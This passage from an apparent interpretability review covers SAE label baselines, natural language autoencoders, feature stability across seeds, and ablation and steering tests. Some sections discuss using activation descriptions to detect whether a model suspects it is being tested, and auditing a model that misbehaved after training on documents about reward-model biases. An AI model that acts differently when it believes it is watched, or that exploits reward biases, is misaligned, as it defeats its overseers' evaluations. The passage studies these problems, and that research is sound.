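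The stricter baselines did worse. With fixed random directions, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and editing to between 0.57 and 0.62. The encoder could still learn when each feature should be active, which is what an input-side label describes, so the best control for labels is the baseline with the fixed random encoder. Only about 30 percent of its features had labels with an accuracy above 0.7. That is still a lot of features, and some had plausible labels, such as "words expressing kindness". This fits Bolukbasi and colleagues' finding that random directions in BERT often have a clear pattern in their top ten sentences.

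The SAEs scored almost the same when tested on picking out a known concept. An SAE with fixed random directions could match the trained one exactly, at 0.70. The test picks the best single feature for each concept from a dictionary of more than 70,000, so some feature will probably match well by luck.

Korznikov and colleagues also found that SAEs could reconstruct artificial data well without finding most of the directions that produced it. They made up 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each example from about 20 of them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, four SAE designs each reconstructed about 71 percent of the variance. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, nearly all of them very common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 percent.

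### A test that untrained dictionaries fail

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes a better test for image models. It starts from concepts that people had already marked in the images, such as a striped belly on a bird. For each concept, the researchers looked for a small group of SAE features that were together active on the images marked with that concept. They then used pairs of artificial images that differed in one attribute, such as a solid belly changed to a striped one. In this example, the features matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. A pair scores +1 for the added concept if its group switches on, −1 if it switches off, and 0 if nothing changes.

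Of the measures Klotz and colleagues tried, only two reliably separated trained SAEs from untrained ones: how well a feature matched the annotations and how it responded to the changed images. This probably works because people fix the concept before anyone looks at the features, whereas an explainer that reads the passages first can choose whatever phrase fits. A search through features can still find a good match by chance, and larger dictionaries make this more likely, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the match that an untrained SAE of the same size achieves. Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better, but their features tended to respond less well to the changed images.

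The method needs annotated concepts, so it can't find a feature that nobody has annotated. It has separated trained from untrained SAEs only on trained image models, so those results don't show how the labels would fare on a random network.

### Activations in plain English

Some researchers now skip the dictionary and have a language model describe activations directly in prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a version of this at Anthropic. It works as follows:

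1. Take one token's activations at one layer of the target model, usually about two thirds of the way through.
2. Give them to the verbaliser, a copy of the target model. A fixed prompt asks for a description, and the activations go in the place where the embedding of a word would normally go. The verbaliser writes four or five short pieces of text.
3. Give only this text to the reconstructor, a copy of the target model that stops at the same layer. It outputs its own guess at the activations.
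4. Compare the guess with the original. Adjust the reconstructor to bring its guess closer, and reward the verbaliser for texts that led to a close guess.

The autoencoder is trained to minimize the average of $\lVert h - r(z) \rVert^2$, where $h$ is the original list of activations, $z$ is the text and $r(z)$ is the reconstructor's guess. The autoencoders for three Claude models explained between 0.6 and 0.8 of the variance, where 0 means no better than always guessing the average activations and 1 means a perfect copy.

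This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In early runs, the verbaliser sometimes produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. To prevent this, the team first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of various text snippets. A penalty then kept the verbaliser from drifting far from the style of these guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the guesses introduce unknown biases. The verbaliser has therefore learned to write descriptions like another model's guesses before it gets any reward for reconstruction.

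### How a false sentence earns a reward

Suppose the verbaliser writes "mentions King Sejong" whenever a text is about a particular Korean dynasty, and none of these texts names a king. The reconstructor meets the phrase only with these texts, so it learns to answer with their typical activations. The reconstruction is then good every time, even though the sentence is always false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report errors of this kind, in which the verbaliser gets the theme right but names a king who isn't in the text.

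*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstruction tests only whether a text *identifies* the activations. A nickname can likewise identify a person without describing him accurately, as when everyone in an office knows that "Tiny" is the colleague who is two metres tall.

The opposite can happen too, and a true and informative sentence can earn nothing. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give an example with activations that point right, left, up or down with equal probability, always with length one. The text "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities. But the reconstructor has to give a single guess, and for a guess of length one the lowest average error is

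$$2 - 2\lVert \mu \rVert$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the directions that the text leaves open. Right and left average to zero, so the error is 2, the same as with no text at all. Lek and colleagues therefore trained a version in which the reconstructor sees a noisy copy of the activations and uses the text to remove the noise. If the noisy copy points somewhere between right and up, "horizontal" is now useful. This version made fewer unsupported claims than the standard one while keeping much of the gain in useful information, though it can still reward a false sentence that helps.

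The descriptions often make false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues broke the descriptions from the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder into separate claims about the input text and had another model check them. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that about 64 percent of the claims about themes were right, compared with 28 percent of those about named people and things and 24 percent of those about details. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

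Lek and colleagues checked the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models and found that the text failed to support, or contradicted, between 76 and 93 percent of the claims in the descriptions. But a judge that read only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. One example shows how both can be true. The text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three names are wrong, but two of the surnames sound much like Grizzell.

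When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. This conflicts with Anthropic's finding that the rate stayed flat, though different models and judges may explain the discrepancy. Their measure also counts a claim as unsupported if the text doesn't back it up, so even a correct statement about the model's plans would count against the verbaliser.

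Two signs help a reader tell true claims from false ones. First, deleting a true claim from a description hurt reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim on the right theme hurt more than deleting an unrelated one, as expected if "King Sejong" carries information about the dynasty. Second, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Recurrence is useful, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because the same verbaliser produced all the descriptions and would repeat its own tendencies.

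### Checking the stories by other means

Claims about what the model is planning or believes can't be checked against the text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested several descriptions by other methods.

The team's most convincing case began when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before "vodka", the one word in the prompt that might have suggested it. The model still answered in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions led the team to guess that somebody had translated training prompts into English and left the responses in the original language. This was a prediction about something outside the network, and the team confirmed it by finding such examples in the training data.

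In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without comment. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on it. A separate method, which traces how SAE features influence an answer, supported the same explanation.

The team also edited descriptions. For a rhyming couplet about a carrot, the description mentioned a rabbit, and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the line then ended in "mouse" or "house". This shows that the reconstructor turns words into activations the model responds to. The result is weaker evidence about the verbaliser, since someone could have written the sentence about the mouse by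 hand.

Šekrst and Geld raise a similar doubt about the method's most important use, detecting whether a model suspects it is being tested. The method's descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a test in more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model itself never mentioned one. More realistic prompts tended to reduce these mentions, and steering the model towards or away from awareness of a test moved them in the expected direction. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would have changed in the same way. The checks show that the descriptions track some difference between tests and ordinary use. To show that the model believes it is being tested, one would need a prompt that looks artificial but that the model has good reason to think is real, or the reverse.

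Anthropic's own announcement was less cautious than the paper. The subtitle of Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) promises to turn "Claude's thoughts into text".

### Reading the activations or guessing?

A verbaliser is a language model with its own knowledge and habits, so a plausible description might come from its expectations. Zhang and Turner tested this by changing the guesses it first learns from. They ran three experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model.

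They began by adding the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess. The verbaliser learned to repeat it, but training on reconstruction removed the sentence completely in fewer than 100 steps. Next they had Claude work a love of Carthage into its guesses through devices such as metaphors about merchants. After 200 steps, only 0.6 percent of descriptions mentioned Carthage.

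Finally, they had Claude write guesses that were related to the text but false. An autoencoder that started from these explained 0.68 of the variance by the end of training, compared with 0.70 for one that started from honest guesses. Yet 99.3 percent of the first autoencoder's claims were wrong. Even with honest guesses to start from, the other autoencoder's share of correct claims fell from 21 percent to 7.6 percent during training.

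The Carthage sentence was the same for every input, so it took up space and gave the reconstructor no information. The false guesses were useful because they changed with the input. Training on reconstruction seems to remove text that carries no information about the activations and keep text that does, whether or not the text is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from research on the codes that artificial agents develop when they are rewarded for being understood. It also notes that nobody had checked how reliably the judge in these experiments recognised false claims.

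The reconstructor may not have needed most of the text. Even the false guesses usually quoted the last token correctly, and Zhang and Turner got a reconstruction score of 0.67 from an autoencoder that had started with only the final paragraph of each guess, which described the end of the snippet. They used a small model and little data, and the Opus 4.6 autoencoder made far more correct claims, so their 99.3 percent may not hold for larger models. But the Opus 4.6 autoencoder also had a lower reconstruction score, 0.61, so a high score is weak evidence that an autoencoder's claims are true.

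Earlier verbalisers, systems that put activations into words, had a related problem. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) describes tests in which the verbaliser got the original input text instead of the target model's activations. On some tasks the activations added nothing, so a good score there couldn't show that the verbaliser was reporting what happened inside the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note the same limitation in their own scored tests, which a language model given the full text would probably pass.

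Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for questions where reading the text would not be enough. They had a small model, Qwen3-8B, judge a blogger's age, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. They worded each question in 32 ways and gave the model either the text or a few descriptions of its activations while it read the text. It did better with the descriptions for almost every wording. The verbaliser that produced the descriptions had no access to the text, so the extra information must have come from the activations. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the text alone, so the text did contain the relevant clues, and Qwen had detected them but could not report them when asked.

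This is good evidence that verbalisers report something real, though it doesn't cover every case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether AI agents could work out why a model misbehaved after it was trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study described biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. With the verbaliser's descriptions, the agents could find the cause without access to the training data, and some descriptions named the Oxford study. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the same model, so its own weights already held information about the study. One could test where the mention came from by giving this verbaliser activations from a version of the model that had never been trained on the documents. If it still named Oxford, the name would be coming from the verbaliser's weights rather than the activations.

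More training doesn't necessarily help. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, the descriptions at first got better at revealing a book's period or the method behind mental arithmetic, then got worse even as reconstruction kept improving. Their ability to reveal that a misleading hint had caused the model's wrong answer never improved much after the early stages. This may be because the activations contain little information about what the model would have answered without the hint.

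False claims about the text are easier to reduce. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage of training in which a judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Accuracy rose substantially, and the only clear drawback was that the verbaliser became less sensitive to concepts injected into the activations. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. But the judge can reward only claims it can confirm from the text, which excludes claims like "The model suspects a test". Training a verbaliser to be reliable about the text may make such claims more believable without making them more likely to be true.

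## Do the same features come back when the analysis is repeated?

Detection scores and comparisons between explainers evaluate labels for a fixed feature. But an SAE feature comes from a training run, and a label can't be more stable than the feature it names. If a plural-noun feature disappears when researchers retrain the SAE from a new seed, its label may still be true of the first dictionary, but the label is poor evidence that the network has a plural-noun feature. The second SAE may have spread the same information over several features with other labels.

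Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, tested whether features with similar directions get similar labels. They paired the features of two SAEs that differed only in random seed, had a language model label both features in each pair, and had a model rate the similarity of the two labels from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with the most similar directions and 1.7 for those with the least similar.

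### Matching features by the angle between them

The features of an SAE have no fixed order, so feature 50 in one run need not correspond to feature 50 in another. Researchers match features across runs by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose that a layer has two activations. The first run learns the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the second learns (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The cosines are:

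| | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.80 |

If we match each feature from the first run with its nearest neighbour in the second, both match (0.8, 0.6). If each feature must have its own partner, we choose the pairing with the highest total cosine, which is 0.80 + 0.80 rather than 0.96 + 0. Most studies count two features as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7, so both features come back under either rule.

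In GPT-2, with 768 activations per token, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so 0.7 is far above chance. It is still a loose standard, because a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, and about half of a feature's squared length (1 − 0.7² = 0.51) can be perpendicular to its partner. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends also reporting how many matched pairs have the same effect when ablated. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that, for some dictionaries, even two SAEs that share every direction and meet the same limit on reconstruction error can activate different features on the same input.

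### The same data with a new seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and the same text, in the same order, and changed only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared only if its direction and its encoder weights both matched it to the same feature in another SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

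Two SAEs with 32,768 entries each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42 percent of their features. Two with about 131,000 entries each, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent. Training more SAEs raised the share of features that appeared in more than one, but only slowly. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

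The unshared features had lower detection scores on average, but some were easy to label. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it, and the partner's vague label, about characters inside longer words, scored 0.56. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair for the contrast, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a feature with a good label may not come back in another run.

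They conclude that SAE features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses. The second point seems right, but low overlap doesn't show that the features in either run are unreal. Song and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data built from 80 known directions, giving each SAE 160 entries. The SAEs recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77 because they used their spare entries differently. When there were 800 true directions and room for only 80, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement between runs to 0.60. Real SAEs are probably closer to the second case, so some of their disagreement likely comes from features that neither run has found cleanly.

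Song and colleagues are more optimistic about real models. On Pythia-160M, with a dictionary of 16,384 entries, matched features had an average cosine of about 0.80, ranging from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common. This does not contradict the 42 percent, which is the share of features above a threshold, not an average cosine. Song and colleagues also used a dictionary half the size and chose the training settings that gave the most consistent features.

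SAEs can also learn similar features because they share a starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so similar features in different layers of that collection may partly reflect the seed. *Aligned Training* (2026) likewise attributes the stability of Archetypal SAEs, which were designed to be more stable, to shared initialization.

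### Dictionaries of different sizes

The seed is arbitrary, but researchers choose the dictionary size, which also changes the features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. A feature that improved reconstruction was new to the smaller SAE, while one that worsened it duplicated something the smaller SAE already represented.

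They found both kinds. An SAE with 1,536 entries had a feature for "make sure", while the nearest feature in the 768-entry SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE made noticeably larger errors on text where the "make sure" feature was active, so it was missing something the larger one had captured.

Other features in the larger SAEs were versions of features in the smaller ones. In *splitting*, several narrower features replace a broad one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Splitting of this kind is fairly harmless, because both labels are true and an analyst can combine them.

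Features can also merge. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six entries can describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square", while a dictionary of nine can have an entry for every combination. A blue square then needs only one active entry, which the SAE's objective rewards even if the network represents colour and shape separately. To look for such mergers, they trained a second SAE on the directions of a 49,152-entry SAE. It broke an "Einstein" feature into parts for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. However, the second SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, and a network could use "Einstein" as a unit even if its direction is close to a sum of simpler ones.

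*Absorption* is more damaging to labels. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 that was active on most tokens starting with "s", but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction included a little of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating the "short" feature made the model much worse at giving the word's first letter, but ablation no longer had much effect if they first removed the "starts with S" part of the direction. So the network did represent "short" as a word starting with "s", and the exception came from the SAE.

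The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are directions at right angles, each present in the amount 1. With a separate entry for each, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A single entry pointing halfway between them copies the input equally well with the amount √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is lower. An SAE that limits the number of active entries also benefits, because it uses one entry instead of two. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, attribute both splitting and absorption to this practice of scoring each input separately, and reduce them with a penalty that compares features across many inputs.

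Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Runs with different seeds use the same sparsity penalty, so a feature could fail to fire on the same inputs each time. A feature that always comes back can therefore still have a misleading label.

### Ninety-six runs on one layer

To learn which features would turn up in nearly every run, we need to compare more than two. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 entries, of which 64 could be active on a token, and the SAEs differed only in their initialization. For each feature in one SAE, the team counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. A feature with a match in 76 of them has a reappearance rate of 76/95, or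 0.8.

The mean rate was about 0.75. About 52 percent of the features were stable, meaning they came back in at least 95 percent of the runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, coming back in at most 5 percent. Longer training reduced the unstable group, which levelled off at about 8 percent after ten billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing random groups of stable features damaged reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing random groups of unstable ones, which made little difference. This was true even though they removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often. These results are averages over ordinary text, so an unstable feature could still matter a good deal in the few places where it is active.

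The labels differed too. Typical labels for unstable features were "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" and "words ending in the substring '-el'", while stable features had labels about phrases, grammar or topics. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the labels for unstable features and 11 percent of those for stable ones. GPT-5 correctly classified features as stable or unstable 88 percent of the time from their labels alone, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

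The stable group of features shrank sharply in a GPT-2 with random weights, even though labels for such a network can still get good detection scores. So the recurring features in the trained network depend on something it learned, and not only on how SAEs work.

Stability also depends on the SAE's design. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs with the original sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features but explained about 83 percent of the variance in the activations, versus 89 percent for the main design. Paulo and Belrose also found the original design more stable, but Song and colleagues found the newer one more consistent.

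### A plane that returns without its axes

The directions of the unstable features from one run lay mostly within a subspace, like a plane inside a room. That subspace also fitted the unstable features from the other runs well, although the individual features had changed.

Two dimensions are enough to show how this can happen. SAE amounts can't be negative, so it takes at least three directions to reach every point in a plane. Suppose that one run learns

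$$a_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad a_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad a_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

and another learns the same three arrows turned by 60 degrees:

$$b_1 = (0.5,\ 0.87), \quad b_2 = (-1,\ 0), \quad b_3 = (0.5,\ -0.87)$$

Each set can reproduce any point in the plane with at most two active entries. The point (1, 0) is $a_1$ alone in the first run and $b_1 + b_3$ in the second, while the point (0.5, 0.87) is $a_1 + a_2$ in the first run and $b_1$ alone in the second. If the activations are spread evenly around the plane, the two dictionaries are equally accurate and equally sparse, so neither has a lower training loss. Yet the closest directions from the two runs have a cosine of 0.5, so by the usual rule none of the three features has come back.

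An explainer would label $a_1$ from texts near (1, 0) and $b_1$ from texts near (0.5, 0.87). Both labels could be accurate, but the seed alone determined which one an analyst would report. If the activations instead lay almost entirely along $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the first dictionary would usually need one entry where the second needed two, and training would favour the first. The axes are arbitrary only if the activations don't single out any axes, or if the SAE can't detect the axes they single out.

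Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example of the second kind, with 100 true directions in a 32-dimensional space, 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but the features in the plane came back only about a quarter of the time. Those 20 directions were still real, and the team could partly recover them from the SAE's errors after specifying how many to look for. An unstable feature is therefore a sign that this method hasn't determined which directions the network uses, though the network may still use a definite set.

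It is less certain how much of the instability in GPT-2 has this cause. The unstable features had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. This is much larger than a plane, and two unrelated subspaces of that size would overlap considerably by chance. The better evidence is that a classifier trained to identify one run's unstable features from their directions did almost as well on another run. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that some unstable features may have a different cause.

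### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue the opposite in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that the network itself builds its activations as the kind of sum an SAE learns, using a fixed set of $M$ directions, which they call atoms. Only a few atoms are present in any one text, and they must be different enough that the amount of each can be recovered from the activations.

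If the texts contain enough different combinations, these assumptions leave only one efficient dictionary. Any smaller dictionary that reproduces the activations exactly must use at least twice as many entries on some texts. This rules out arbitrary axes only for networks that satisfy the assumptions, so Peng and colleagues looked for consequences they could test.

The main one is the *recovery principle*, which states that an SAE too small to hold every atom will learn the most common ones, and that a larger SAE will keep these and add rarer ones. Number the atoms from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be the share of texts that contain atom $i$. An SAE with $m$ entries is sure to recover atom $i$ if

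$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant. The atom has to be common compared with all the atoms beyond the first $m$ put together. The theorem also requires that the SAE be close to the best possible for its size and allow the right number of active entries, and that no two atoms always occur together.

The guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only with the square root of $m$, so a dictionary 100 times larger has 10 times as many. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the guarantee covers.

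The theory leads to three predictions:

1. Many features in a small SAE have matches in every larger one.
2. SAEs trained on different texts share the features that are common in both.
3. A large enough SAE has both broad features and the narrower ones beneath them, so a broad feature that disappears through splitting or absorption should eventually return.

Peng and colleagues tested these on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers for uses such as search. They trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on about 90 million texts. About 70 percent of the features in the 4,096-entry dictionary had a match in all five larger ones. SAEs trained on different collections shared between 26 and 59 percent of their features. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the shared portion was at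 most 15 percent.

They tested the third prediction on word prefixes, places and species. The smallest SAE for Google's embedding model had a feature for words starting with "a", which was active on 96 percent of words starting with "ab". In the SAE with 2,048 entries, the best "a" feature was active on only 24 percent of the "ab" words, much as the "s" feature had missed "short". In the SAE with 131,072 entries, the best "a" feature was active on 95 percent of them.

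Peng and colleagues explain this by comparing SAE features to molecules. Suppose a network has atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat". An SAE with one entry available for them learns a mixture that is active on all pets. With two entries, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no feature covers all pets. With three, it can learn all the atoms. Some polysemantic features could also be molecules. One feature in a 4,096-entry SAE responded to both mathematical transforms and the *Transformers* films. The largest SAE had a separate feature for each. But this explanation treats the largest SAE's features as atoms, and a larger SAE might split them again.

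### Where the two sides disagree

The two papers differ less in their measurements of seed dependence than in their conclusions. In this table, the Pythia and Llama figures come from Paulo and Belrose. The others come from Peng and colleagues, who retrained three of their SAEs with a new seed.

| Model | Entries | What had to match | Features shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's embedding model | 512 | Direction | 92% |
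| Google's embedding model | 4,096 | Direction | 87% |
| Google's embedding model | 32,768 | Direction | 54% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Direction and encoder | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | Direction and encoder | 30% |

Size accounts for much of the apparent conflict between 92 percent and 30 percent. At 32,768 entries, the gap is only 12 percentage points, and the embedding study used the easier rule. The sides also emphasise different quantities. Between 4,096 and 32,768 entries, the share of matched features fell from 87 to 54 percent, but their number rose from 3,564 to 17,856. The share matters more to someone who wants a complete list of features, while the number matters more to someone asking whether larger SAEs find more reproducible features.

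The matching rule explains less, but it still has some effect. Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, found that requiring each feature to have its own partner hardly changes the result. The property used to compare features matters more. When Peng and colleagues matched features by when they were active rather than by direction, the share of features from 4,096-entry SAEs that persisted in every larger SAE fell from 73 to 60 percent for Google's model and from 69 to 66 percent for the other. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a loose and a strict measure, and other studies would be easier to compare if they did the same.

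Whether the same features come back could depend a great deal on the type of model. An embedding model has to summarise a whole text in one list of numbers, while a language model's layers also handle spelling and punctuation and predict the next token. Many of the unstable features in GPT-2 concerned fragments of words, which may matter little in a summary. Peng and colleagues leave language models' internal layers for later work.

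A deeper disagreement is about how many entries should be active at once. Leask and colleagues made their dictionaries 128 times larger, while the average number of active entries stayed between 35 and 44. If the atomic theory is right, such a tight limit forces an SAE to learn combinations like "blue square", and their result shows only that the limit was too low. Peng and colleagues raised the limit from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew. When they gave the smaller SAEs the higher limit too, the dip in the "a" feature disappeared.

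But when Gerasimov and colleagues raised the limit from 32 to 80 in seed experiments on language models, the stable share fell from 62 to 50 percent and the unstable share rose from 5 to 12 percent. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap with a higher limit. Raising the limit brings back broad features in one kind of model but seems to make features less reproducible in another.

Peng and colleagues compared seeds only for dictionaries of up to 32,768 entries, so we don't know whether the broad features that return in their largest SAEs would return in every run. One could train SAEs with 131,072 or more entries on a language model's layers, using several seeds and different limits. If the atomic theory is right, the number of shared features should keep growing, and the "starts with S" feature should include "short" in every run. If some of the activations have no preferred axes, part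 of the dictionary should keep changing from seed to seed at any size.

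## Does changing a feature do what its label says?

A feature can appear in every training run with the same label and still have no effect that fits the label. If researchers train ten SAEs and find a "plural nouns" feature in all of them, they know a good deal about what activates it. But they have only observed the network, which might behave the same without the feature. To find out whether the feature has the effect its label implies, they have to change it and see how the output changes.

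### From a label to a prediction

In an example from Barez and colleagues, a neuron corresponds to "blue" if it is strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and if changing it can shift the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. Detection tests cover the first condition. The second needs an experiment, and "blue-related concepts" is too vague to specify one. The analyst has to decide which prompts to use, which output words count as blue-related, and how large a shift is enough.

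If the label "plural nouns" is right, ablating the feature should affect verb agreement. When the analyst ablates it on "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet", probability should move from "are" to "is". As in Harding's test of use, it isn't enough for the output to get worse in some other way, such as probability moving from "are" to various unrelated words.

Many labels are too vague to yield a prediction. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, and found the words "related to" in more than 30 percent of them. One label was "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. Another was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If that neuron is inactive on question marks, it's unclear whether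 the label is wrong.

### Ablation and steering, step by step

Ablating an SAE feature takes five steps:

1. Run the network on a prompt where the feature is active, up to the layer that the SAE describes.
2. Have the SAE rewrite the activations as a sum of dictionary entries.
3. Set the feature's amount to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and add up the entries again.
4. Put the result back into the network and let the later layers finish the run.
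5. Compare the output with that of a run in which the feature is still present and everything else is the same.

The fifth step is easy to get wrong because an SAE's copy of the activations is never perfect, so putting the copy into the network changes the output even when no feature is missing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) therefore compare two runs that both use the SAE's copy, one with the feature and one without it. One can also keep the original activations and add the SAE's error back after the edit.

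The analyst also has to know what ablating other features would do. Suppose ablating the plural feature lowers the probability of "are" from 0.90 to 0.70. If ablating a random feature that is about as active usually lowers it to 0.72, the result is hardly evidence for the label.

Hoang and colleagues show what a convincing comparison looks like. They gave Gemma 2 2B four kinds of task that it had to solve from the prompt: copying the word that had followed an earlier phrase, giving the label that the prompt attached to certain words, applying a rule about made-up categories ("every storpist is a stopin"), and translating single words. For each task they picked out the SAE features that were active on nearly all the prompts and ablated them together. As a control, they ablated 20 other sets of the same size with similar activity. They used only prompts that the model had answered correctly,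 so accuracy started at 100 percent. These are the results for an SAE that keeps the *k* largest amounts:

| Task | Features ablated | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after ablating similar random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Labels from the prompt | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Rules | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translation | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

The effect was weaker in an SAE with the original sparsity penalty, where the model still copied correctly 95.7 percent of the time, compared with 98.3 percent when random features were changed. But changing the chosen features hurt performance more than changing random ones in all 12 combinations of task and SAE design. The experiment shows that each group of features matters to its task, but not that every feature in the group does.

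Steering with the "plural nouns" feature should make "The key to the cabinet" more likely to continue with "are", but the analyst must choose how much of the feature's direction to add. A natural unit is the largest activation the feature reaches on ordinary text. Adding several times that much puts the network into states that never otherwise occur, and it may produce gibberish or a single repeated word regardless of what the feature stands for. Steering therefore needs a control too, such as adding vectors of the same length in random directions.

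Ablation and steering can give opposite results for the same feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a tiny artificial network that represented 22 known properties in eight numbers. For every property, a well-trained SAE had an entry that lay along almost the same line as the network's representation of that property. Yet two of the 22 entries were never active when their property was present, so ablating them did nothing. In a badly trained SAE, this was true of 17 of the 22 entries.

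In some of these cases, steering with the idle entry worked very well. The network had represented two properties as opposite ends of one line, as it might with "hot" and "cold". Researchers often count two directions as a match even if they point opposite ways, so an entry for "hot" also counts as a match for "cold". But an SAE's amounts can't be negative, so the entry stays at zero on cold inputs. It can't detect "cold", and ablating it there changes nothing, although *subtracting* its direction makes the network treat the input as colder. When Bal looked for 83 concepts in a published SAE for GPT-2, seven had a close match, and one of those seven entries was inert.

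### An early test of GPT-4's labels

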